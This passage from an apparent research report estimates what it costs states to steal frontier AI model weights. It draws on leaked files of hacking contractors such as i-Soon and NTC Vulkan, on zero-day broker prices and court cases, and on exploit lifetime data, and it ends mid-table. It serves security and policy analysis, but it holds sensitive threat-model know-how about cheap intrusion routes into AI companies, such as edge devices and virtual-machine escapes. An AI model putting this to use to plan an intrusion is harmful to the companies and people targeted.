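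Several of the other indicators are poor proxies for espionage capability. The index ranks Singapore third and Malaysia 12th in foreign intelligence capability, but Iran 25th and North Korea 29th, probably in part because it counts high-tech exports. Voo and colleagues reason that these products may give the exporting country's intelligence service access to data abroad. That is possible, but the indicator credits countries that assemble electronics for foreign firms, whether or not their spies have any access to the products.

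Adding up scores also favors breadth over excellence in one area. A state that scored 20 on every objective would total 160 out of a possible 800, more than a state with a perfect 100 in foreign intelligence and nothing elsewhere. Stealing one company's model weights requires a few excellent teams, the right tools and enough time, which add little to such a total.

The theft of model weights does not clearly fall under foreign intelligence. Voo and colleagues exclude commercially sensitive information from that objective and put industrial espionage under building up the technology industry. Only one of the ten tests of intent for the technology objective concerns attacks. Others cover membership of standards committees, investment in cyber research and plans to attract investors. North Korea ranks 21st on this objective, although its hackers steal billions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

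The IISS tiers avoid some of these problems, because a researcher can discount a misleading count or use a leaked document. They also have a separate category for offence, but the published tier covers all seven categories together, so a state with the world's best attackers and poor defences would be in Tier Two. Breaking Defense reports that to join Tier One, Russia would need better cyber security and a larger share of the digital market as well as top-end tools. A 2021 Washington Times commentary made a similar objection, distinguishing cyber power from the ability to wage cyber warfare. The IISS researchers judged the offensive capability of the United States, the country they ranked highest, "probably more developed" than any other, but thought its full potential "largely undemonstrated".

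Neither ranking can be converted into RAND's grades of attacker. A position on a list does not show how large the gaps between states are, or whether the state in tenth place could mount an operation of the top grade, OC5, against a target it badly wanted. Both rankings put the United States, China, Russia and Britain near the top. This agreement adds some confidence, but less than two independent measurements would, because both rely heavily on the same public record of attacks, leaks and official statements.

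The broad indicators may be more useful for judging which states could exploit stolen weights. Running a frontier model for many users takes computing power and engineers, which are more likely to be found in a country with large technology firms and many patents. China ranks first on the technology objective and second on capability alone, while North Korea ranks last on capability. This suggests that North Korea would find it harder to put a stolen model to wide use, though it could still sell the weights or rent computing power abroad.

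## What do leaked files show about the contractors that states hire?

Leaked company files give more direct evidence of what states spend on hacking than any ranking of cyber power does. Governments buy some of their hacking from private firms, and a few of the firms' contracts, price lists and chat logs have become public. The most useful files, leaked in 2024, come from the Chinese contractor i-Soon and include prices for individual break-ins. Files from the Russian firm NTC Vulkan came out in 2023. Two more leaks followed in 2025, one from a hacker's own computer and one reportedly from the Chinese firm Knownsec, and both are harder to interpret.

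### What i-Soon sold, and to whom

On 16 February 2024 an anonymous account began uploading i-Soon's internal files to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) reported more than 500 documents. According to *Unmasking I-Soon*, an analysis by the security company SentinelOne, the files included sales brochures, screenshots and thousands of messages between employees and clients.

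SentinelOne named the Ministry of Public Security (the national police), the Ministry of State Security and the army as clients of i-Soon, but the buyers seem to have been local offices. Drew Thompson, a former US defence official cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community*, found clients only at provincial level and below. The U.S. Department of Justice later charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers. Its indictment, *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*, counts at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries among the firm's customers, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. Local bureaus presumably have smaller budgets than the ministries in Beijing, and many of their requests concerned dissidents, exiles and religious groups.

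The firm had over 100 employees at times. Prosecutors put its revenue at tens of millions of dollars in 2021, and its executives expected about $75 million by 2025. But the leaked chats show employees complaining about long hours and low pay, gambling at work and hoping for jobs at bigger rivals, while the founders worried about flagging sales. Nobody has published a payroll from the files, and the complaints alone aren't enough to estimate labour costs.

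i-Soon sold tools as well as stolen data. Its products included software for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords), for cracking passwords and for taking over Outlook, Gmail and Twitter accounts. It also offered a snooping device that looked like a power bank and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*, communications equipment for agents working abroad. SentinelOne found none of this surprising. The firm advertised an arsenal of zero-days too, but that is a sales claim, and the Chinese state has its own supply through rules that require vendors to report flaws to the government.

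SentinelOne concluded that i-Soon appeared to have compromised at least 14 governments, as well as universities, NATO and pro-democracy groups in Hong Kong. The true number of victims is uncertain because the files do not always make clear whether i-Soon had broken into an organisation or only meant to (Recorded Future, 2024).

The files are probably genuine. SentinelOne initially called their authenticity undecided, and Hotham and Teng (2024), reporting for the news agency AFP, could not immediately verify them. *Data From Chinese Security Services Company i-Soon Linked to Previous Chinese APT*, by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, later linked the files to earlier Chinese campaigns, and another researcher traced an internet address in them to attacks on Tibetans' phones that Citizen Lab had described in 2019. Thousands of consistent chat messages would be much harder to forge than an address,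 which could be copied from a published report. The indictment is further evidence, though prosecutors may have drawn on the leak themselves. The defendants are at large, so no court has tested the charges.

### What a routine break-in costs

SentinelOne found the fee for Vietnam's economy ministry in a leaked list of targets. The Star Tribune, reprinting a New York Times report, published other prices from the files. Dark Reading's *iSoon Contractor Helps the PRC Hack Foreign Governments, Companies* quoted figures in yuan that Dakota Cary, a China specialist at SentinelOne, had posted online. The price range for email inboxes comes from the indictment.

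| What i-Soon sold | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the private website of Vietnam's traffic police | Under $15,000 | Star Tribune |
| Contents of one hacked email inbox | $10,000 to $75,000 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Data from Vietnam's interior ministry or its statistics office | 350,000 yuan each (about $48,000) | Dark Reading |
| Data from Vietnam's economy ministry | $55,000 | SentinelOne |
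| Software for disinformation campaigns and hacking accounts on X | $100,000 | Star Tribune |
| Personal information behind social media accounts | $278,000 | Star Tribune |

The prices for break-ins are far below the budgets in RAND's upper grades. The $10 million ceiling for an OC4 operation would pay for break-ins at about 180 ministries at $55,000 each. Cary thought the low price reflected supply, particularly compared with the market for vulnerabilities, where one exploit can cost far more. If so, China has plenty of people who can do this kind of work.

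However, i-Soon's price for a hacked inbox is not the same as the cost of hacking it. The firm charged for each inbox it successfully hacked, so it paid for failed attempts itself. A state that does its own hacking has to pay for those too. The fee must also cover a share of the firm's tools and servers, which it reuses for other clients.

i-Soon's revenue gives a rough idea of how much work a fee could pay for. If the company earned $20 million a year with 100 employees, it earned $200,000 per employee. An inbox sold for $10,000 would pay for about two and a half weeks of one employee's work, and one sold for $75,000 would pay for four and a half months. The revenue and headcount figures are both at the low end of what prosecutors allege, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it suggests that a typical job took a small team weeks rather than years. The inboxes can't have been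 the whole business, because earning $20 million would take at least 267 sales a year even at the highest price.

These figures are weak evidence of what it costs to break into a well-defended target. i-Soon's buyers were local offices, and many of its victims had weak security. In 2017, its employees tried and failed to phish more than 100 staff of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. In 2018, a former employee sent similar emails to about 63 accounts at the Commerce Department and one of its agencies. That attempt also failed, partly because the agency used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password. The price list therefore mostly covers jobs that were feasible for a firm of this kind.

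Some hackers in the same market may have breached harder targets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) alleges that a hacker named Yin Kecheng took part in the breach of the US Treasury in late 2024, and that an associate used i-Soon to sell data Yin had stolen. Contractors may be capable of more than i-Soon's record suggests, but the release gives no price for the Treasury data, and there is no evidence of what a state pays for contractors' best work.

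### Competition and resale

SentinelOne described i-Soon as a company competing for "low-value hacking contracts" from many agencies. Mei Danowski, a former intelligence analyst, told Krebs on Security that firms in this business constantly poach each other's employees and tools. One competitor, Chengdu 404, sued i-Soon over a software contract, and Danowski thought one of the two firms had probably been the other's subcontractor. American prosecutors had already charged several Chengdu 404 employees with hacking.

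Risky Business' *The I-Soon Data Leak* includes a leaked chat in which one participant offers stolen data, admits to being "really short of money" and proposes a lower price. The other replies that the buyers have seen a sample and don't think the data is worth paying for. The seller had already done the hacking and could not recover the expense.

This happened because i-Soon often broke in and then looked for a customer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, i-Soon staff stole emails from the New York State Assembly in 2022 and then tried to sell them to several branches of the Ministry of State Security. They also gave data from one Hong Kong newspaper executive's account to the police in February 2017 and to the Ministry of State Security that May. The bureaus sometimes work independently of one another, so a firm can offer the same inbox to several of them.

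Copying data costs almost nothing, so contractors have an incentive to resell it. If three bureaus each paid $55,000 for the same files, the state would spend $165,000 on one break-in. The bureaus would waste $110,000, but that money would stay with a Chinese firm and take up no more hackers' time. If trained people are scarcer than money, the state loses less by paying for the same files repeatedly than by repeating the operation.

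Contractors that hack on speculation also attack targets that no government asked for. The Justice Department says that much of the stolen information was of no interest to the Chinese government, and that the hackers sold it to others. SentinelOne concluded from i-Soon's many clients that a contractor's past targets are a poor guide to its future ones.

### NTC Vulkan

Most of what is public about NTC Vulkan, a Moscow IT company, is about building tools. An anonymous whistleblower, angry about the war in Ukraine, gave the company's files to journalists. The Washington Post's *Secret Trove Offers Rare Look Into Russian Cyberwar Ambitions* described more than 5,000 pages from 2016 to 2021, including manuals, technical specifications, emails, contracts and financial records.

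SecurityWeek's *Leaked Documents Detail Russia's Cyberwarfare Tools, Including for OT Attacks* summarises the security firm Mandiant's analysis of three projects. Scan, from 2018 and 2019, was for large-scale data collection, including details of weaknesses in foreign systems. Amesit, from 2016 to 2018, was for monitoring and manipulating what people see online, and also had uses against industrial equipment. Krystal-2B, from 2018 to 2020, was a platform for training operators by simulating coordinated attacks on targets such as transport and utilities.

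Vulkan's most clearly identified client is Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Security researchers call this unit Sandworm, and the US government has blamed it for two blackouts in Ukraine. The Guardian, one of the newspapers that worked on the files, also linked Vulkan to the FSB and the SVR, Russia's domestic and foreign intelligence services. The documents are probably authentic, since TechSpot's *Leaked 'Vulkan Files' reveal Russia's cyberwarfare operations* reports that five Western intelligence agencies and several independent security companies confirmed their authenticity. Vulkan and the Kremlin did not answer the Washington Post's questions.

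But authentic documents can describe tools that nobody ever used. Mandiant found no evidence of how or when the tools could be used, and SC Media's *Russian IT firms work on hacking tools implied in leaked documents* notes that there was no clear sign Vulkan had used the contracted capabilities. The Washington Post found mock-ups of a user interface with possible targets, among them Switzerland's foreign ministry. A designer might have included the ministry to make the screen look realistic, so the mock-up doesn't show that anyone attacked the ministry.

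Vulkan's training platforms and scanning systems serve many operations, so they are part of F, the standing cost of a programme. A bureau that buys a stolen inbox from i-Soon is paying D, the direct cost of one operation. A state can outsource either. It can also hire outside engineers for its tools while keeping the most sensitive break-ins for its own officers, and the Vulkan files are consistent with Russia working this way.

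### The workstation in Phrack

In August 2025 the hacker magazine Phrack published *APT Down* by Saber and cyb0rg (2025), both pseudonyms, who had copied data from the computer and a rented server of someone spying on South Korea. They concluded that the operator belonged to Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group. The data, which they took around 10 June, included records of phishing against South Korea's military counterintelligence command, email software from the foreign ministry, thousands of officials' digital certificates, and tools for querying Onnara, the platform on which South Korean officials handle documents.

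Their case for Kimsuky rested on Korean system settings, web domains and code that resembled the group's earlier campaigns, and working hours that matched Pyongyang's. They had doubts because the operator translated Korean into Chinese and took a Chinese public holiday off. They "cautiously" supposed that he was a Chinese hacker working for both governments, and raised the possibility that he had planted the North Korean clues.

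South Korean security firms were more inclined to link the operator to China. AhnLab's *Larva-25010* found that his main language was Chinese and that he spoke no Korean, though it thought he had worked with Kimsuky. S2W's *Detailed Analysis of Phrack's APT Down* (2025) judged a direct tie to the North Korean group unlikely. *Inside the Kimsuky Leak*, from the American company DomainTools, described a hybrid of North Korean attribution and Chinese resources. The language evidence seems stronger than the evidence from his working hours, since Pyongyang is only one hour ahead of Beijing.

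The evidence that the theft happened is stronger than the evidence about who did it. South Korea's interior ministry later confirmed signs that someone had hacked Onnara. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry had detected them in July and that the intelligence service was investigating. This may not be independent confirmation, because Phrack's editors had begun warning South Korean agencies in June. In War on the Rocks' *The Leak That Targeted the Leakers* (2025), Andrew Horton, a security executive, accepted that the data appeared genuine but suspected that an intelligence service had arranged the publication. He pointed out that the leakers never explained how they got in, that they warned the victims and that their article was unusually polished. Careful amateurs might do all three, so his suspicion is weak evidence about who was behind the leak. His advice to "treat the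 code as real and the story as contested" is still sensible.

It isn't certain that the operator was a contractor. AhnLab thought he was part of a corporate organisation and found that he worked from nine to six on weekdays, with no activity at weekends or on public holidays. One of his tools came with a note, in translation, to "contact us if the exploit fails", which suggests that someone else supplied and supported it. Saber and cyb0rg also believed that he was using a stolen licence for a commercial program that analyses software. If so, he had access to a government's internal network while using a mixture of supplied exploits and pirated tools, so sustained access to a government doesn't always require the resources of RAND's highest grade.

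### Knownsec

The Knownsec leak is the least certain of the four. In November 2025, more than 12,000 files "purportedly" from this large Beijing security company surfaced online, according to Costello's *The KnownSec Files* (2026). They were on GitHub only briefly. Resecurity, a threat intelligence company that says it acquired the complete set, reports in *Knownsec Data Breach* that someone then apparently sold the data on underground forums, and it suspects an insider. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026) is based on only 65 images of documents.

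These files have therefore been checked less thoroughly. Costello combined them with corporate records of the firm's ownership and government ties, which can confirm who Knownsec's customers are but not that a given document is real. Resecurity's account agrees with DomainTools' on several figures, but it would if both had copies of the same files. China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of any breach. The leak probably came from Knownsec, but claims about particular operations need more evidence than they have.

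Both analyses describe a database of targets with 24,241 organisations and 378,942,040 internet addresses. It is more like a map, built from Knownsec's scanning of the whole internet, than a list of computers the company had broken into. It can't be such a list, because it holds about 9 percent of all the addresses that the internet's older numbering system allows. Resecurity also lists stolen data, such as 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records and 3 terabytes of call logs from the South Korean phone company LG Uplus. The operator in the Phrack case also had passwords for LG Uplus's internal servers, which might point to shared suppliers or just to a popular target. Risky Business' *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked*, an early look at the leak, found it "rather benign" compared with i-Soon's.

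The files contain one possible price, the note "391" on a project to build a platform for mapping foreign networks. Resecurity reads it as 39.1 million yuan of government funding, or about $5.6 million, which is about 100 times the fee for Vietnam's economy ministry. This reading of one short note is weak evidence, but it would fit the pattern in the American budget, where shared tools and infrastructure cost far more than any single intrusion. Knownsec also has ordinary customers, including banks, universities and phone companies, whose fees help to pay for engineers and scanning equipment that the state can use too.

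### Cheaper work, more leaks

Outsourcing routine espionage saves the state money. A bureau doesn't need its own hackers, pays for results, and can choose among firms that undercut one another. Contractors can also obscure the state's role, and prosecutors say China used them for this. But the state hands its secrets to people who may be underpaid and angry. Danowski thought a disgruntled employee had probably leaked the i-Soon files, and a whistleblower leaked Vulkan's.

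In the cost formula, hiring a firm lowers D but raises q, the chance of exposure. One leak can also reveal many operations. Suppose a state saves $50,000 on each of 400 routine operations a year by outsourcing them, or $20 million in total. If the firm has a one-in-ten chance each year of a leak that would cost the state $60 million in lost tools and access, the expected loss is $6 million, and outsourcing still saves money. But if exposing a single top-priority operation would cost $300 million, the same one-in-ten chance means an expected loss of $30 million, which is probably more than a contractor could save. This invented example suggests why a state might buy hacked email inboxes from a firm like i-Soon but use its own staff against a frontier AI company.

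Contractors could still target AI companies. The hackers whom the Justice Department charged alongside i-Soon's employees allegedly targeted American technology companies for profit, without waiting for an order. Modest defences may make an attempt unprofitable for such hackers, since a fee of $75,000 covers only a few months of one person's work, though model weights would presumably sell for much more than the contents of an inbox. A contractor who obtained only an employee's password could also try to sell it to a state team able to go further.

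## What does a zero-day exploit cost?

i-Soon charged its clients tens of thousands of dollars for a break-in. An exploit for a well-defended product costs far more, at least on paper. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, advertises $5 million to $7 million for one that takes over an iPhone, and a Russian competitor has offered $20 million. (A broker is a firm that buys exploits from researchers and sells them to governments.) The sales on public record are much smaller, mostly between $40,000 and $1 million, but hardly any of them were for a complete iPhone chain.

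The most reliable prices come from court records and official disclosures, because a prosecutor or government has to vouch for them. These are rare, and the sales that end up in court tend to be unusual. Leaked emails and contracts record ordinary sales, but the best of them are more than ten years old. Advertised prices are plentiful and recent, but brokers may never pay the maximums they advertise. Journalists' estimates depend on which dealers would talk to them and how honest those dealers were.

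Prices also depend on how far into a device an exploit gets the attacker. A flaw in a phone's browser usually gives the attacker control of only one walled-off part of the program, called a sandbox, and reaching the rest of the phone takes further exploits. Apple, which pays researchers to report flaws, offers up to $300,000 for a chain of exploits that escapes the browser's sandbox. The award rises to $1 million if the chain also runs the attacker's own software with any permissions the attacker chooses. Multiplying the price of one exploit by the number in a chain therefore doesn't give the price of the chain.

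### What brokers advertise

Most brokers used to keep their prices private. Netragard (2010), an American security company that also dealt in exploits, disclosed only that its bids started at around $15,000. But in 2015 Zerodium publicly offered $1 million for an iPhone hack, then halved the offer, as Fortune (2016) reported. When Crowdfense opened in 2018, its $3 million offer was the highest public price for such tools, according to VICE's *Startup Offers $3 Million to Anyone Who Can Hack the iPhone*. The next year, Zerodium raised its top price from $1.5 million to $2 million, for a zero-click exploit, which needs no action by the victim, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks*.

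In 2023 Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg, offered $20 million for tools to hack iPhones and Android phones. The highest public offers at the time were $2.5 million from Zerodium and $3 million from Crowdfense, according to SecurityWeek. Crowdfense published a new price list in 2024. SC Magazine reported its price ranges for individual products, and SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* gave its top price, which was for a zero-click chain that arrives by text message. The newest large offer came from Advance Security Solutions, which opened in the Emirates in August 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025).

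| Year | Broker | Target | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Netragard | Any exploit it accepts | Bids from about $15,000 | Netragard |
| 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1 million, later $500,000 | Fortune |
| 2016 | Exodus Intelligence | iPhone | $500,000 | Fortune |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android | Up to $3 million | VICE |
| 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, zero-click | Up to $2 million | SecurityWeek |
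| 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | Up to $20 million | SecurityWeek |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $5 million to $7 million | SC Magazine |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Android | Up to $5 million | SC Magazine |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | WhatsApp or iMessage | $3 million to $5 million | SC Magazine |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Chrome browser | Up to $3 million | SC Magazine |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Phone, zero-click by text message | Up to $9 million | SecurityWeek |
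| 2025 | Advance Security Solutions | Any phone, by text message | Up to $20 million | Red Hot Cyber |

Crowdfense's figures look the most credible of the recent ones. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* still used Crowdfense's 2024 price list in its early 2026 market survey. According to Security Affairs, Crowdfense prices partial chains in proportion to full ones, and its payouts start at $10,000. A broker that only wanted attention would have little reason to publish its lowest prices.

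The $20 million offers deserve more doubt. CPO Magazine thought the simplest explanation for Operation Zero's offer was that the firm never meant to pay close to that much. Its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that phones had become harder to hack and that his competitors were probably paying more than their outdated price lists showed. Crowdfense's new list partly supports his claim, since its top price tripled a few months later, but that price was still less than half of Operation Zero's.

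The second $20 million offer adds little support to the first as evidence of a market price, because the two firms are allegedly linked. When the US government sanctioned both in February 2026, the Treasury alleged that the man who runs Advance Security Solutions had materially assisted Zelenyuk or supplied him with goods or services, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*. Sanctions make it riskier for a Western researcher to sell to either firm, so these offers may now attract fewer sellers than a smaller offer from a lawful buyer.

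Some advertisers may not be serious buyers. The website of IRIS C2, which claims to be a company in Virginia, advertises million-dollar payouts for exploits. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) found that two convicted felons run it and that their recent ventures included fake intelligence companies.

### How fast prices have risen

Advertised prices have clearly risen, but the rate depends on the starting year. Zerodium's iPhone offer doubled from $1 million in 2015 to $2 million in 2019, or about 23 percent a year. Measured from 2016, when the offer was $500,000, the increase was nearly 80 percent a year. The 2015 offer was partly a publicity stunt, which is a reason to leave it out, but the stunt may also have made the 2016 offer unusually low.

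Crowdfense allows a cleaner comparison. Its top price for a full chain went from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, or about 25 percent a year:

(9 / 3)^(1/5) ≈ 1.25

Part of that increase may reflect extra work, because Apple and Google have added protections and a chain may have needed more exploits in 2024 than in 2019. The price of the same amount of work has probably risen more slowly. A state choosing whom to hack cares about the total price, which has grown much faster than intelligence budgets. The $25.1 million that the NSA set aside for outside purchases in 2013 would buy three of Crowdfense's best iPhone chains today.

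Phone makers have also raised their offers. Apple paid at most $200,000 when its reward programme started in 2016. In October 2025 it doubled its top award to $2 million for exploit chains comparable to those in commercial spyware, and bonuses can more than double that sum, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (2025). Google set its top Android award at $1 million in 2019, for a remote takeover that also defeats the security chip in its Pixel phones.

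Apple's $2 million award is well below Crowdfense's $5 million to $7 million, but the gap overstates how much more a researcher would earn from the broker. Apple is certain to be in business next year, selling to it is legal everywhere, and the researcher can publish the work and build a reputation on it. A broker typically pays in instalments and stops if the flaw gets fixed, and it may also want months of maintenance. A $2 million award might therefore compete with a $5 million offer. For a state that buys exploits, Apple's awards take some flaws off the market by getting them fixed, and they set a minimum price that brokers have to beat.

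### Why routers and firewalls are cheaper

A thief who wants model weights needs to get into a company's network, and can do so through edge devices (the routers, firewalls and remote-access appliances at the network's border) as well as phones. Trend Micro found that the Nvwa Project, a Chinese broker that has since closed, had listed much lower prices for flaws in edge devices than for exploits against phones and computers.

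Several differences explain the gap. Phone makers have spent more than a decade on sandboxes and other barriers, so an attacker needs to chain several flaws together. Many edge devices run older code with fewer internal barriers, and the internet-facing part may already have full control of the machine, in which case one flaw is enough. Edge devices also have to accept connections from strangers to do their job, while a phone exploit has to arrive through a message or web page that Apple or Google has taken care to filter.

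Attackers also have many known flaws to choose from. VulnCheck, a vulnerability data company, counted 181 flaws in edge devices that attackers were known to have exploited, based on 2025 data. Nearly half affect devices that their makers no longer support, and an attacker has no reason to pay for a secret flaw in a machine whose known flaws will never be fixed. More than three-quarters of the 181 were missing from the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, which many security teams use to decide what to fix first.

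Demand probably also helps make phone exploits more expensive than firewall exploits. A phone gives access to one person's messages, location and microphone, which dozens of governments want for spying on critics and opponents, and spyware firms buy exploits on their behalf. Fewer buyers have the staff to make use of a firewall exploit, because the hard work starts once they are inside the network.

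An AI company's phones may therefore be expensive to break into while its network is not, and a rational attacker takes the cheaper route. But the device at the network's border does not hold the weights. Large companies and cloud providers run many virtual computers on each physical machine, and an attacker who controls one virtual computer may need to break out of it to reach the others. In 2019 Zerodium offered up to $500,000 for exploits that broke out of virtual computers running on VMware's and Microsoft's software, after raising its VMware price from $100,000 to $200,000 earlier that year, according to SecurityWeek.

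If a state had to buy an edge exploit for $200,000 and an escape from a virtual machine for $500,000, the total of $700,000 would be 7 percent of the $10 million ceiling for an operation at OC4, the second-highest of RAND's attacker grades. The first price is invented and the second is an old advertised maximum, but even if both were five times higher, the exploits would take up about a third of the ceiling. The price of exploits alone probably doesn't keep a standard state operation out of a company's network.

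### What buyers have paid

One of the earliest documented sales shows how little sellers knew about the market and how much the price depended on the buyer and the intended use. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), Charlie Miller, a former NSA employee, described selling a flaw in Linux to a US government agency. One agency had offered $10,000. Another agreed to $80,000 so quickly that he concluded he had asked for too little, but it made the price conditional on the exploit working against a particular version of Linux. It did not, and he accepted $50,000.

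The fullest record of ordinary sales comes from the internal emails of Hacking Team, an Italian firm that sold spyware to governments. A hacker leaked the emails in 2015, and that year the security researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich used them to trace the firm's purchases. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian developer, sold it exploits for Adobe's Flash player starting at $45,000 and kept the right to sell them to others. Sellers charged more for exclusive rights. Netragard listed an exploit for Adobe's document reader at $100,000 and accepted $80,500, and another broker listed a Windows exploit at $150,000 and accepted $95,000.

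In those two sales, the buyer paid 20 and 37 percent less than the seller first asked. It paid Toropov in monthly instalments, a common arrangement that protects the buyer if the software vendor fixes the flaw. Both facts suggest that buyers usually pay less than the quoted price. But Hacking Team was a fairly small buyer with modest needs, so its emails are poor evidence of what an agency such as the NSA pays for the best exploits.

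In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into the iPhone of one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015, after failing to get past the passcode. James Comey, then the bureau's director, hinted that it had cost more than he would earn in the rest of his term, and reporters worked out from this a price of at least $1.3 million. Senator Dianne Feinstein later gave the figure as $900,000, which would make the reporters' estimate more than 40 percent too high. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the seller was Azimuth Security, an Australian firm. The method was for one old model, the iPhone 5C, and required physical access to the phone, so developing it was easier than developing a remote attack on a current phone.

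### The exploits that Peter Williams sold

Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sells exploits to the United States and its closest allies. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian who became Trenchant's general manager, stole at least eight of its tools and sold them to Operation Zero under the name John Taylor. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. These are the best-documented recent sales of exploits to a broker that serves a state.

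His contracts were worth up to $4 million, and he received $1.3 million for the exploits he delivered, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia (*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) names Operation Zero as the buyer and gives the same $1.3 million. The journalist Kim Zetter, writing in her publication Zero Day, found in the court documents that his upfront payments came to more than $1.3 million, so the total may be somewhat higher.

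The eight items averaged $162,500 each, or $500,000 counting what the contracts promised. Neither figure is comparable to the broker's $20 million offer, which was for tools that take over a phone completely. The U.S. Department of Justice's release of the same title describes what Williams sold as "cyber-exploit components". A component may be one link in an exploit chain, and prosecutors have not disclosed which products the eight were for.

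The individual contracts in Zero Day's account are more useful than the average:

| Contract | Promised price | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022, the first | About $240,000 | More if the exploit worked and he kept it up to date |
| December 2023 | $2 million | In line with a reward the broker had advertised that September |
| June 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 at once, then two payments of $100,000 |

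These three add up to $2.74 million, which leaves about $1.26 million for the other five, or roughly $250,000 each. Most of the components were therefore worth about as much to the broker as the first, and one was worth eight times that.

The December 2023 contract is a rare case where the price paid for an exploit can be compared with the price advertised for it. The broker agreed to the $2 million it had advertised, but it probably did not pay all of it. Williams had received the $300,000 due immediately on the 2025 contract. If he received only $1.3 million in total, at most $1 million came from the December 2023 contract, and less if he was paid anything on the other contracts. The rest presumably depended on the exploit continuing to work. An advertised price can therefore be twice what the seller receives, even when the broker has agreed to pay it.

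These prices may have been unusually low for two reasons. Williams had not paid for the tools, so any price was a profit, and he could hardly seek competing offers. He was also selling tools that other customers already had. He learned that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, which suggests that Operation Zero had resold it. The Treasury says that Operation Zero passed his tools on to at least one unauthorised user, according to The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026). A broker that can sell the same code several times might recover what it paid from the first customer or two.

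The tools were worth far more to Trenchant. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. According to Zero Day, that figure came from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools alone were worth about that much. The court cancelled the hearing where Trenchant was to argue for its losses, and ordered him to pay the company $10 million on top of the $1.3 million he already owed. Even $10 million is nearly eight times what he received. The comparison is loose, because a company's lost sales differ from a price, but it suggests that a state can sometimes get an ally's or enemy's best tools for much less than they cost to make, if it finds the right employee.

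### Building instead of buying

The most capable states make many of their own exploits, and the cost of these is mostly salaries. The best data come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of more than 200 exploits that a private group had built or acquired between 2002 and 2016. Once the developers had found a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. The NSA's GENIE programme cost an average of $350,000 per person in 2013, and at that rate 22 days of one person's time costs between $20,000 and $30,000.

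Those 22 days of work cost much less than brokers pay for an exploit, mainly because they leave out the expensive part, which is finding the flaw. Weeks of searching can produce nothing. The programme also has to test the exploit on every version of the product and repair it after updates. Many of the products in the RAND data were easier to break into than a current iPhone. The 22 days are best read as the cost of writing an exploit once someone has found a flaw.

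A company's total spending on exploit development includes the cost of failed attempts. WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware firm NSO Group in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 of its users, and the case went to a jury in 2025. Trial evidence showed that NSO spends tens of millions of dollars a year developing ways to install its software on phones. WhatsApp repeatedly closed the routes NSO used, and NSO built new ones, even after the lawsuit began. If such a firm spent $50 million a year and produced ten working chains, each would cost $5 million, the bottom of Crowdfense's range for an iPhone. With 25 chains, each would cost $2 million. The number of chains is a guess, but these estimates suggest that prices of several million dollars reflect the normal cost of this work and not just exaggeration by brokers.

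A state without such a team can rent spyware from a vendor. According to a 2016 price list obtained by the New York Times, NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones, or $115,000 per phone in total. Renting suits a government with a few dozen targets, but it would be a poor choice for stealing frontier weights, because the vendor would learn whom its customer was targeting and phone spyware covers only the first steps of the theft.

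For a state that already owns a $7 million exploit chain, the marginal cost of using it is the expected cost of replacing it. If the operation has a one-in-five chance of exposing the chain, that expected cost is $1.4 million.

If an AI developer protected its weights with hardware or software that nobody else used, brokers would have no matching exploit in stock. The state would have to find the flaws itself, and the resulting exploit would work against only that company. That operation would therefore bear the whole cost, including failed searches, but the total might still be only a few million dollars, which a top-priority operation could easily afford.

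## How long does a zero-day exploit stay usable?

A state can't judge the price of an exploit without knowing how long it will last. A $2 million exploit chain costs less than $300,000 a year if it works for seven years, but the full $2 million if it fails after one. An exploit can fail because somebody else finds and reports the flaw, the vendor happens to rewrite the faulty code, or a victim catches an attacker using it. Most of the public data cover the first case.

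### The exploits that RAND tracked

The best evidence on exploit lifetimes is still Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), the RAND study that produced the 22-day figure for building an exploit. They obtained the records of a private research group they call BUSBY and checked the status of each of its 207 exploits as of March 2016.

| What had happened to the flaw | Exploits |
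|---|---|
| Still secret, in a product the vendor maintains | 66 |
| Still secret, in a product the vendor has abandoned | 13 |
| Others found it and the vendor issued a fix | 69 |
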